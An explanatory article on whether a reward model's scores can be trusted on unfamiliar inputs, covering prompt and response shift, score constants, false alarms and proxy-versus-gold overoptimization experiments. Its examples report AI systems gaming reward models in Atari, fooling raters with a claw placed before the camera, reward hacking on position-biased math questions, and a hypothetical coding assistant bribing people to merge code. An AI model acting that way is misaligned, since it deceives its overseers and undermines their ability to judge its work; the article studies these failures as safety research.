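# Checking a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs before using it to judge a policy

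## Reward models, policies and unfamiliar inputs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score, meant to reflect how much people would favor that response. Developers fit it to human judgments, then use it to train a second model, the policy, to write responses that earn higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three steps: teach a language model to imitate demonstrations, fit a reward model to people's choices between outputs, and run reinforcement learning against that reward model.

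After training ends, developers can use the reward model to score the policy's behavior in new situations. This works only if the reward model is accurate in those situations, which may be off-distribution, meaning unlike the data it was trained on. If they are, a low score can result from the policy behaving badly or from the reward model scoring it incorrectly.

### Learning a score from comparisons

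Reward models usually learn from choices between two responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the usual reason in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. The resulting record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but no numerical score.

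To get numbers out of such records, developers assume a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73 percent, and a lead of 3 points raises it to about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scoring function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, that function is a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B) into a single score.

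Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Take any quantity C(x) that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score for that prompt:

(r(x, y₂) + C(x)) − (r(x, y₁) + C(x)) = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁).

Adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves every predicted choice between those responses the same, so data comparing responses to the same prompt cannot determine C(x). An answer to a medical question that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1, because the gap may come from different values of C(x) for the two prompts.

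### Training a policy and judging one

The leftover constant is harmless in training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Training depends on how responses to the same prompt score relative to one another.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, noted that people also use reward models after training, to assess how well responses adhere to the rewarded behavior. If the assessment compares two policies on the same prompts, the constant C(x) appears in both averages and cancels. It does not cancel when someone applies a fixed cut-off, such as flagging every response that scores below zero, or compares a policy's average on familiar prompts with its average on new ones. The latter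 comparison is a natural way to check whether good behavior carries over, but some or all of a drop in the average could come from a difference in constants.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compares reward models with evaluation metrics, the automatic measures that researchers use to grade generated text. The two do nearly the same task, yet fewer than 10 percent of the citations in Gehrmann's sample cross from one field to the other. Gehrmann also discusses where the fields should stay separate and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A reward model used to train a policy has been that policy's target, so if the same model later judges the policy, it will be grading responses that training selected for the high scores it gave them.

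### Prompt shift and response shift

An input to a reward model consists of a prompt and a response, and either can be unfamiliar. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Under prompt shift, the prompts change, as when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts has to score summaries of news articles. Under response shift, the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different source, such as another language model or an updated version of the same one.

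LeVine and colleagues measured how each kind of shift affects one reward model's accuracy on an English summarization dataset. They translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and counted how often the model gave the higher score to the response people preferred.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
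| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Unfamiliar responses reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. In a further experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly replaced, inserted and deleted words in increasing amounts. When responses were lightly scrambled, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. Confidence fell to match accuracy only when the text was far from anything in the training data, so the model was overconfident on the mildly unfamiliar responses. These results come from one reward model, and translation is a crude kind of shift. LeVine and colleagues don't claim that scrambled text resembles real-world inputs.

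Outside controlled experiments, the shifts tend to occur together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) evaluates reward models across several preference datasets, and moving from one dataset to the next changes the prompts, the source of the responses and the labeling rules at once. For instance, one harmlessness dataset records which response is safer, while another applies several responsible-AI criteria. If accuracy drops between them, part of the drop may come from the change in what counts as a right answer rather than from the reward model.

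Prompt shift usually comes from outside, when users or testers bring new requests. Response shift needs no outsider, because optimization produces it. RLHF typically maximizes the average score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of its starting policy. The exact solution to this problem has a simple form, given in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) among other places:

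π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Optimization multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose one kind of response makes up 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers to some prompt and scores 2 points above everything else. Its share rises to about 5 percent when β is 0.5 and to about 75 percent when β is 0.25.

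If the comparison data came from the starting policy, they contain hardly any responses of that kind, so the 2-point lead is close to a guess, though it may be a good one. The formula contains only the score, so an undeserved lead has the same effect as a deserved one. A reward model may have a blind spot, a kind of response that it consistently scores too high or too low. If the score is too high, training pushes the policy toward that kind of response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists the likely blind spots: styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the feedback data.

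Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put both shifts into one inequality. They define reward-model error as the learned score minus the target score for the same prompt and response. On the policy's own outputs, the average error can then be no larger in size than

C_prompt × C_policy × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution).

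C_prompt grows as the new prompts differ more from the labeled ones, and C_policy grows as the policy differs more from whatever produced the labeled responses. Each factor equals 1 when there is no difference. If the typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the factors are 2 and 3, the error bound rises to 0.05 × 2 × 3 = 0.3.

The inequality gives a worst case rather than a forecast. It also requires that every response the policy now gives had some chance of appearing in the labeled data. Preference labels usually aren't enough to calculate the last term, which requires the target scores themselves. The inequality usefully separates the two shifts, which Tang and colleagues stress have different causes and remedies. Labels on new prompts do little to address drift in the policy's responses to old ones.

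### A correct reward and a wrong goal: CoinRun

Classic video game experiments illustrate both worries, one about the policy and the other about the reward model. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used the game CoinRun to show that a correct reward is not enough to ensure that a policy learns the intended goal. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved it to random places.

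The agent still dodged obstacles competently and ran to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin. The reward was correct, since a fixed rule in the game's code gave points only for collecting coins. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points on every training level, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations although its training reward was correct. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that methods which choose training levels by the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable result, are more robust to this problem than training on randomly varied levels.

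An agent with a misgeneralized goal still acts competently, unlike one that simply breaks down. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed just as skillfully and collected repeated penalties.

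Language models can fail in the same way. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned grade-school math problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on a version in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct. On test questions with shuffled options, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82 to 31 percent, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26 to 94 percent. Some models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning but still chose A. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so an ambiguous reward can lead to this failure but doesn't always.

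The wrong goals are also systematic, so a policy at fault can misbehave consistently. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on more than 100 different training sequences, then offered them pairs of objects in combinations they had not seen before. A single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

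### A faulty reward model: the Atari experiments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses the coin example and contrasts it with goal misspecification, where the goal given to the model imperfectly represents the intended one. A learned reward model with a loophole fits that description, and the early demonstration of such a loophole came four years before the CoinRun demonstration.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the game score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each under two seconds long, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. The agent learned from the reward model, with some expert play to start it off. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points, so the team could check the reward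 model against the real score.

Normally the reward model kept receiving new labels on the agent's current behavior. For one experiment, the team froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes in the reward model. The frozen model's score climbed while the game score collapsed, so anyone watching only the first score would have thought the agent was steadily improving. Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda for the whole approach, presented the result as an example of an agent gaming its reward model. Researchers have since tracked both kinds of score for language models, with a larger reward model in place of the game score. They have also trained new policies on a frozen reward model as a way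 to test the reward model.

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen, meaning it no longer learned from new feedback. While annotators were still providing labels, they could mark a new trick as bad once the agent used it often enough. This is somewhat reassuring for training but less so for judging a policy, because a reward model used for that months later is normally frozen too.

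Leike and colleagues argued that unfamiliar inputs are a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy. If the policy fails on such inputs but the reward model still works, further training can sometimes fix the policy. Correcting the reward model itself requires new judgments from an outside source.

### Accurate against what

In both examples, the researchers could tell which model was at fault because they had something to check against besides the two models. They could see whether the agent reached the coin, and they could read the game score. Each served as a reference standard, which is whatever judgment a given check treats as true. A reward model's accuracy is always relative to a specific reference standard, and choosing a different one can change whether the model counts as accurate.

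When Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators instead of a program for Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward diverged from the game score, partly because the humans penalized the character's death and the game does not. That penalty is an error when measured against the game score, but the reward model had correctly learned what the annotators wanted.

Language models rarely come with a game score, so researchers rely on other standards:

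- A gold reward model is usually a larger reward model that plays the part of the truth in an experiment. A smaller proxy reward model learns from the gold model's labels, and researchers can then compute the proxy's error on any response at little cost. The gold model is true only by stipulation.
- An answer key settles whether a response is correct, for tasks such as math where that question has a definite answer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses one to label all 25,600 responses that a policy produced in each training run. A key has nothing to offer on tone or tact.
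- A human label is a person's verdict on a response or a pair of responses. It comes closest to what a reward model is supposed to predict, but it costs the most, and people disagree. Gehrmann cites an agreement rate of 73 percent among the raters behind one large dataset of judgments on summaries.

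## Why a score alone cannot show which model erred

A developer who scores a policy in a new setting usually ends up with one average. To see what goes into it, write r̂(x, y) for the reward model's score of response y to prompt x, and r*(x, y) for the score that the reference standard would give. The reward-model error e(x, y) is the first minus the second, so for every response

r̂(x, y) = r*(x, y) + e(x, y).

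Now average over the prompts in the setting and the responses that the policy writes to them. The left side becomes the policy's average score, S. On the right, the first term becomes the policy's true value, V, and the second becomes E, the average reward-model error on the policy's own outputs:

S = V + E.

This holds exactly, whatever the two models are like, because it is only the definition of error with an average taken. If the score changes between a familiar setting and a new one, the same subtraction gives

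change in S = change in V + change in E.

The developer observes the left side. The right side has two unknowns, and one equation can't determine both.

Suppose the average score falls from 0.70 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human labels had earlier put the true value on familiar prompts at 0.68, so the reward model's error there was +0.02. The policy may still be performing at 0.68, while the reward model now scores it 0.13 too low. Or the error may have stayed at +0.02 while the policy fell to 0.53. The policy could even have fallen to 0.40, in which case the score shows only about half of the decline. A worst-case limit on the error narrows these possibilities only if it is small. With the limit of 0.3 used in the earlier example of the inequality by Tang and colleagues, a score of 0.55 fits any true value from 0.25 to 0.85.

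E can change even when the reward model is frozen, because E is an average over inputs and the new setting supplies different inputs. When a developer compares two policies on identical prompts, each policy has its own E because it writes its own responses.

### An older version of the same problem

Researchers in other fields knew this identity before RLHF. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) studied records that show only the outcome of the action taken. A hospital, for instance, learns how patients fared on the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared on another. To judge a new treatment policy, one can fit a reward model to the records and average its predictions over the actions the new policy would choose, which Dudík and colleagues call the direct method. They show that its bias is equal in size to the model's average error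 on those actions, which is E.

E tends to be large because people fit the model without knowing which policy it will later judge, so it may be accurate mainly for actions that this policy rarely takes. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) calls direct methods "notorious" for their bias and attributes this bias to covariate shift, a change in the inputs while the rule linking inputs to rewards stays the same.

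Dudík and colleagues tested the direct method on nine standard classification datasets with complete labels, so they knew the real error rate of each classifier they were judging. They then hid all but one randomly chosen outcome per example, estimated the error rate from the remaining outcomes, and repeated this 500 times. The direct method had a much larger bias than two methods that reweight the recorded outcomes. The bias came from the reward model, which was linear and too simple for the task. Poor coverage wasn't the cause, because the random choice gave every action an equal chance of appearing. Data that cover the policy's behavior therefore make a small E more likely but don't guarantee it.

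Scoring more responses doesn't help either, because it reduces the random variation in the direct method's estimate but not the bias. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 100 responses has a standard error of 0.02, and the average over 10,000 has a standard error of 0.002. A bias of −0.13 would be just as large in both averages, but the second would look far more trustworthy.

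A small E doesn't mean the individual scores are accurate. Errors of +0.2 on half the responses and −0.2 on the other half average to zero, so the policy's overall score is right while every individual score is wrong. Scattered errors tend to cancel in a large average, but errors from a blind spot don't, because they all have the same sign.

### False accusations and false acquittals

If we reduce the problem to yes-or-no judgments, the policy behaves either well or badly in the new setting, and the reward model judges that behavior either correctly or incorrectly.

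| | Reward model right | Reward model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behaves well | High score: correct clearance | Low score: false accusation |
| Policy behaves badly | Low score: correct accusation | High score: false acquittal |

A low score can mean that the policy did badly or that the reward model underrated it, and the score alone does not show which. A high score is ambiguous in the same way, because the reward model may have overrated the policy. In CoinRun, the low score correctly reflected the policy's failure, since the game's own code recorded the missed coins. The Atari agents that exploited a frozen reward model received high scores they did not deserve. Both models can also be partly at fault, as when a policy has become somewhat worse and the reward model exaggerates the decline, producing a low average.

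A check against human labels can miss a reward model's error if the humans made the same mistake. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy trained from human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the human supervisors rewarded it. A reward model that reproduced their labels perfectly would have shown no error when checked against them, even though it was badly wrong about whether the claw had grasped the ball.

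False accusations can be dangerous because they lead developers to retrain a policy that was behaving well. Suppose a reward model scores short answers too low, and a policy answers a new kind of question briefly and correctly. The developers see low scores and retrain the policy against the same reward model. The policy starts to pad its answers and the scores recover. In terms of the identity, V has gone down and E has gone up by more, but to the developers, retraining appears to have fixed a fault in the policy.

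The same ambiguity arises in the other direction, when people judge a learned reward function by the common test of training a policy on it and watching the policy act. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that when the policy fails, it is often unclear whether the reward function was wrong or reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy for it. A successful policy can also hide an error in the reward function. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned the ranking A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, and the mistake becomes visible only when A is no longer reachable.

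*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* therefore recommends examining the learned reward function directly. One existing method measures its distance from the true reward function, which works on benchmarks where researchers have that function. Outside benchmarks, people use reward learning because they can't write the true function down, so they need something else to compare the learned one against.

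### A worked example with 1,000 responses

Developers often use a reward model to flag any response that scores below a cut-off. Two rates measure how well this works: sensitivity, the share of bad responses that the model flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable responses that it does not flag.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, 50 of which are truly bad. On familiar inputs, the reward model has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, so it flags 40 of the bad responses and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 950 good ones. On unfamiliar inputs, the policy is as good as before and the reward model's sensitivity is unchanged, but it wrongly flags 10 percent of the good responses.

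| | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Truly bad responses | 50 | 50 |
| Bad responses flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Good responses flagged | 19 | 95 |
| Total flagged | 59 | 135 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 68% | 30% |

The number of alarms more than doubles although the policy has not changed. An analyst who assumed that the old error rates still applied would look for the number of bad responses, b, that satisfies

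0.80 × b + 0.02 × (1,000 − b) = 135.

The answer is about 147, nearly three times the real number. Even if the policy had written no bad responses on the unfamiliar inputs, the reward model would have flagged 100 good ones, more than the total on familiar inputs.

False alarms affect the number of flags so much because most responses are good. Compared with the familiar case, each additional percentage point of good responses wrongly flagged adds 9.5 flags. If the policy instead gets worse by one percentage point, writing 10 more bad responses, that adds only 7.8 flags. So a slight loss of specificity can look like a clear decline in the policy.

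The number of flagged responses can also stay nearly the same while the policy gets worse. Suppose the number of bad responses doubles to 100 and the reward model's sensitivity falls to 40 percent, with specificity still at 98 percent. The reward model then flags 40 bad responses and 18 good ones, a total of 58, compared with 59 on the familiar inputs. In either case, human labels on a sample of the new responses would reveal the change and allow a corrected count.

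### Comparing scores across prompts

The extra false alarms in the example could come from the constant C(x), which training leaves undetermined, even if the reward model judges responses to the same prompt correctly relative to one another. Suppose the scores of good responses to familiar prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 2 percent of them fall below the cut-off. If C(x) is about 0.8 points lower on the unfamiliar prompts, 10 percent of good responses fall below it. The same shift would raise the share of bad responses flagged from 80 to about 95 percent, if their scores have the same spread. The reward model would still rank the responses to each prompt exactly as before.

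*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score cannot be read as a probability, and that uses such as safety gating need an extra calibration layer to convert scores into probabilities. That layer needs labeled examples. If they all come from familiar prompts, the conversion will include those prompts' constants and may be wrong for other prompts.

Averages have the same weakness. Say that a policy's responses score 2.1 on average on everyday questions and 0.4 on legal questions, which are new to the reward model. The drop of 1.7 points looks alarming. The remedy is to have the reward model also score a reference response to each prompt, such as one from the starting policy, and subtract:

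r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y_ref).

Both scores contain the same C(x), so it cancels.

| Prompts | Policy's average | Reference average | Policy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Legal questions | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Relative to the reference, the policy does slightly better on the legal questions. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a lead of 0.8 corresponds to a 69 percent chance that people prefer the policy's response, and a lead of 1.0 to 73 percent. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler form of this comparison. It reports average reward and a win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained policy's response outscores the starting policy's.

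Subtracting the starting policy's score shows how much better the policy is than the starting policy, so a lead of 1.0 on legal questions may only mean that the starting policy answers them terribly. The subtraction also removes only the error that the two responses share. If the policy has picked up a habit that the reward model overrates and the starting policy lacks, the lead still includes the undeserved points.

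Changes to training can set the constant instead. Eisenstein and colleagues needed this because they were combining the scores of several reward models, each with its own constants. For each training pair, they added a small penalty proportional to the square of the two scores' sum, which pushes the sum toward zero. This makes different reward models' scores for the same prompt comparable. But the penalty pushes the sum toward zero whether both answers are excellent or both are dreadful, so the scores still can't be used to compare quality across prompts. Reward models that learn from ratings of individual responses, such as whether a text is toxic, don't have the free constant.

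Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. It favors mixed pairs because their quality tends to differ more, which makes them easier to label correctly. The labels would also carry information about the difference between C(x₁) and C(x₂), since the constants no longer cancel. But annotators would have to decide, for example, whether a medical answer is better than a poem, and it isn't obvious what that judgment would mean.

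### Bad behavior and its cause

Even if a developer has checked the reward model against human labels on the new inputs and found that the policy does behave badly there, the failure may still not be goal misgeneralization. The formal definition by Langosco and colleagues requires both that the policy earns a low reward in the new environment and that its actions fit an agent pursuing some goal better than they fit a device with no goal.

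The first condition requires a correct measurement of the reward in the new environment, which CoinRun's code supplied. If the measurement comes from a reward model with a blind spot, a policy that competently does what people want could seem to meet both conditions. Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* guards against this by requiring that the behavior be undesirable as well as low in reward, but someone then has to establish, without relying on the score, that it is undesirable.

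Researchers disagree about how to classify the failure even with a correct reading. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is what best describes the system's behavior. A gap between the ideal and design objectives leads to specification gaming, in which the system exploits a flawed objective. A gap between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization. Classifying a new failure this way requires asking what reward the design objective would have given in a situation that never came up in training.

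It can be hard to tell which model erred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. They speculate that training consisted mostly of innocuous questions, so that "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the question is harmless" earned the same rewards. That would make the advice a case of goal misgeneralization. But the labelers were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, and might have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that labelers would have disagreed. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to the paper, suggests that the failure could be classed as goal misgeneralization if the labelers would have preferred a polite refusal, and as specification gaming otherwise. According to the post, such questions will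 likely become harder to settle as systems grow more complicated.

Having a reward model score the advice and the refusal leaves the original problem in place, because its scores on such questions are guesses about labels that nobody gave. It also raises the question of what counts as the design objective. If the reward model scores the advice highly but the labelers would have rejected it, the failure is specification gaming when the design objective is the reward model, since the policy did what it was rewarded for, and goal misgeneralization when the objective is the labelers' judgment.

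A similar difficulty arises with Shah and colleagues' hypothetical coding assistant. Programmers reward it for useful code changes, and it eventually bribes people to click the "merge" button. Training gave the same rewards whether the design objective was code that a careful programmer would judge useful or simply a click on the button. The assistant has departed from the first objective but fulfilled the second.

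Ngo accepts that asking about the original reward works when the new environment resembles the old one, or when the reward function is very general. After a large shift, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function to the new environment. Ngo therefore proposes looking at what caused the policy's behavior. If nobody trains the policy in the new environment, the reward it would have earned there cannot have influenced its behavior. Its behavior comes from the rewards it received in training and from its inductive biases, meaning the tendencies of the model and the training method to generalize in particular ways. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* similarly argues that loss functions need not express what the designers want, because their role is to shape the model during training.

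On the causal view, blame depends on how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehavior. The rewards were at fault if correcting a few training examples would have been enough, while the inductive biases were at fault if the policy would have gone wrong under almost any plausible rewards. Ngo calls this a rough classification, since both factors contribute to every action.

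The causal argument is sound within its scope, but the reward in the new situation still matters. A reward model that has been accurate against a suitable reference standard on such inputs can be used to estimate r*(x, y) for the new prompt and response, and so to judge whether the behavior is bad. What caused the behavior is a separate question about the policy's history. If two copies of InstructGPT gave the same advice about stealing, one because labelers had rewarded harmful answers and the other because it had generalized badly from harmless ones, an accurate reward model would give both the same score. Ngo's argument also stops applying once developers train the policy on scores from the new setting, because those scores then influence its later behavior.

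It matters which model erred because the remedies differ. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that plans ahead using two learned models, one that predicts how the world responds to its actions and one that predicts reward. Improving the world model should make the policy less likely to fail through incompetence. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the policy will plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

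Evidence about the cause has to come from the training record or from new training runs. In a game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. The researchers then trained another agent with the same rewards on episodes of 100 steps, which were long enough to include periods without monsters. It behaved almost exactly like the agent trained on 200 steps. The low apple count showed that the first agent did poorly, but only the comparison between training runs showed that longer training episodes could fix the problem without any change to the rewards.

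## Experiments in which a larger reward model stands in for the truth

In experiments that treat a gold reward model's scores as the truth, researchers can measure all three terms of the identity S = V + E, where S is the policy's average score, V is its true value and E is the average reward-model error. They train a smaller proxy on the gold model's labels, then measure how the proxy's errors grow as a policy changes.

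### The gold setup, step by step

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design at OpenAI. They wanted to know how far one can push a policy toward higher reward-model scores before its true quality stalls or falls, which they called overoptimization. Answering that with human labels would have been very expensive, because the effects are small and every curve needs many measurements. They did the following instead:

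1. They took InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as the gold model.
2. They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt from a policy and recorded whichever response the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, and they held back 10 percent for validation.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the comparisons, just as they would have trained on human choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
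4. They optimized a policy against a proxy without using the gold model at all.
5. They scored the optimized policy's responses with both models, at many stages of optimization.

For step 4 they used two methods: reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, and best-of-n, which samples n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

The gold score serves as r*(x, y), so subtracting it from the proxy's score gives the reward-model error on any response, including responses unlike anything in the 100,000 pairs. The two models' scores must be in comparable units, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores to make the starting policy average zero, and rescaled the proxies to fit the gold model's confidence on the validation pairs.

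A gold model also lets researchers check whether the optimization method is at fault. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained one policy against a proxy and another directly against the gold model, with identical settings. They then divided the proxy-trained policy's gain in gold score by the gold-trained policy's gain. For example, gains of 1.2 and 2.0 points give a ratio of 0.6. A low ratio suggests that the proxy is at fault, because a weak optimization method would have limited both gains. This comparison is possible only in such experiments, because it requires training a policy directly on the scores treated as the truth.

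### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n, this distance depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score. The results fitted two formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
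- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α controls the initial rise and β the later loss. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

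Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and that the proxy score rises along a straight line, 1.1 × d. (The real proxy scores were roughly linear, though a straight line did not predict them well.)

| d | KL (nats) | n | Proxy score | Gold score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 2.2 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
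| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4.4 | 0 | 4.40 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, then falls to 0.75 at d = 3. By d = 4 the selected responses are no better than the starting policy's. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who saw only that column would pick the last row. The gold score is the same at d = 1 and d = 3, but the proxy score is three times higher at d = 3.

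With reinforcement learning, the logarithm makes the loss build up more slowly, and the peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. With the same two numbers, d would be about 20 at the peak, which is a KL of roughly 400 nats. This only illustrates the shape, because the fitted coefficients differ between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL.

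Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so they withstood more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

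Gao and colleagues also tried adding the usual KL penalty to reinforcement learning. In their setup it worked like stopping early. At a given KL, the penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one, but not a higher gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Why random noise cannot explain the fall

One might suspect that the proxy is simply a noisy copy of the gold model. Choosing the response with the highest noisy score favors responses with lucky noise, so the true score will be lower than the proxy score suggests. Gao and colleagues worked out how much lower. Let X be the gold score, Z independent noise and X + Z the proxy score. If X and Z both follow bell curves, the expected gold score of a response whose proxy score is x̂ is

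E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If both averages are zero and the noise varies as much as the gold score, the fraction is one half. A proxy score of 2 then means an expected gold score of 1, and a proxy score of 4 means an expected gold score of 2. The fraction is smaller for noisier proxies but always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Noise of this kind makes the gold curve flatter than the proxy curve, but it can't cause the downturn in the gold curve seen in the experiments.

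Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to off-distribution responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the proxy would learn to reward length. Optimization would then produce answers far longer than any in the data, and the proxy would keep rewarding extra length after it had stopped helping.

The formula assumes well-behaved noise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If errors have heavy tails and true quality does not, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the minimum score for keeping a response rises without limit, the average true quality of the kept responses returns to the average before any selection. Independent noise can therefore make average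 quality rise and then fall, if its tails are heavy enough. With light-tailed independent errors, average quality keeps growing, provided that quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues then sampled scores from two open reward models and found distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores but had little success. A policy that used the best sequence in 1 percent of its responses would have moved more than 13 nats to gain about 0.03 points. These results make heavy-tailed noise an unlikely explanation for the downturn, at least in models like these. They add that errors in practice don't seem to be independent of quality, which fits Gao and colleagues' account.

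### How much optimization the data can support

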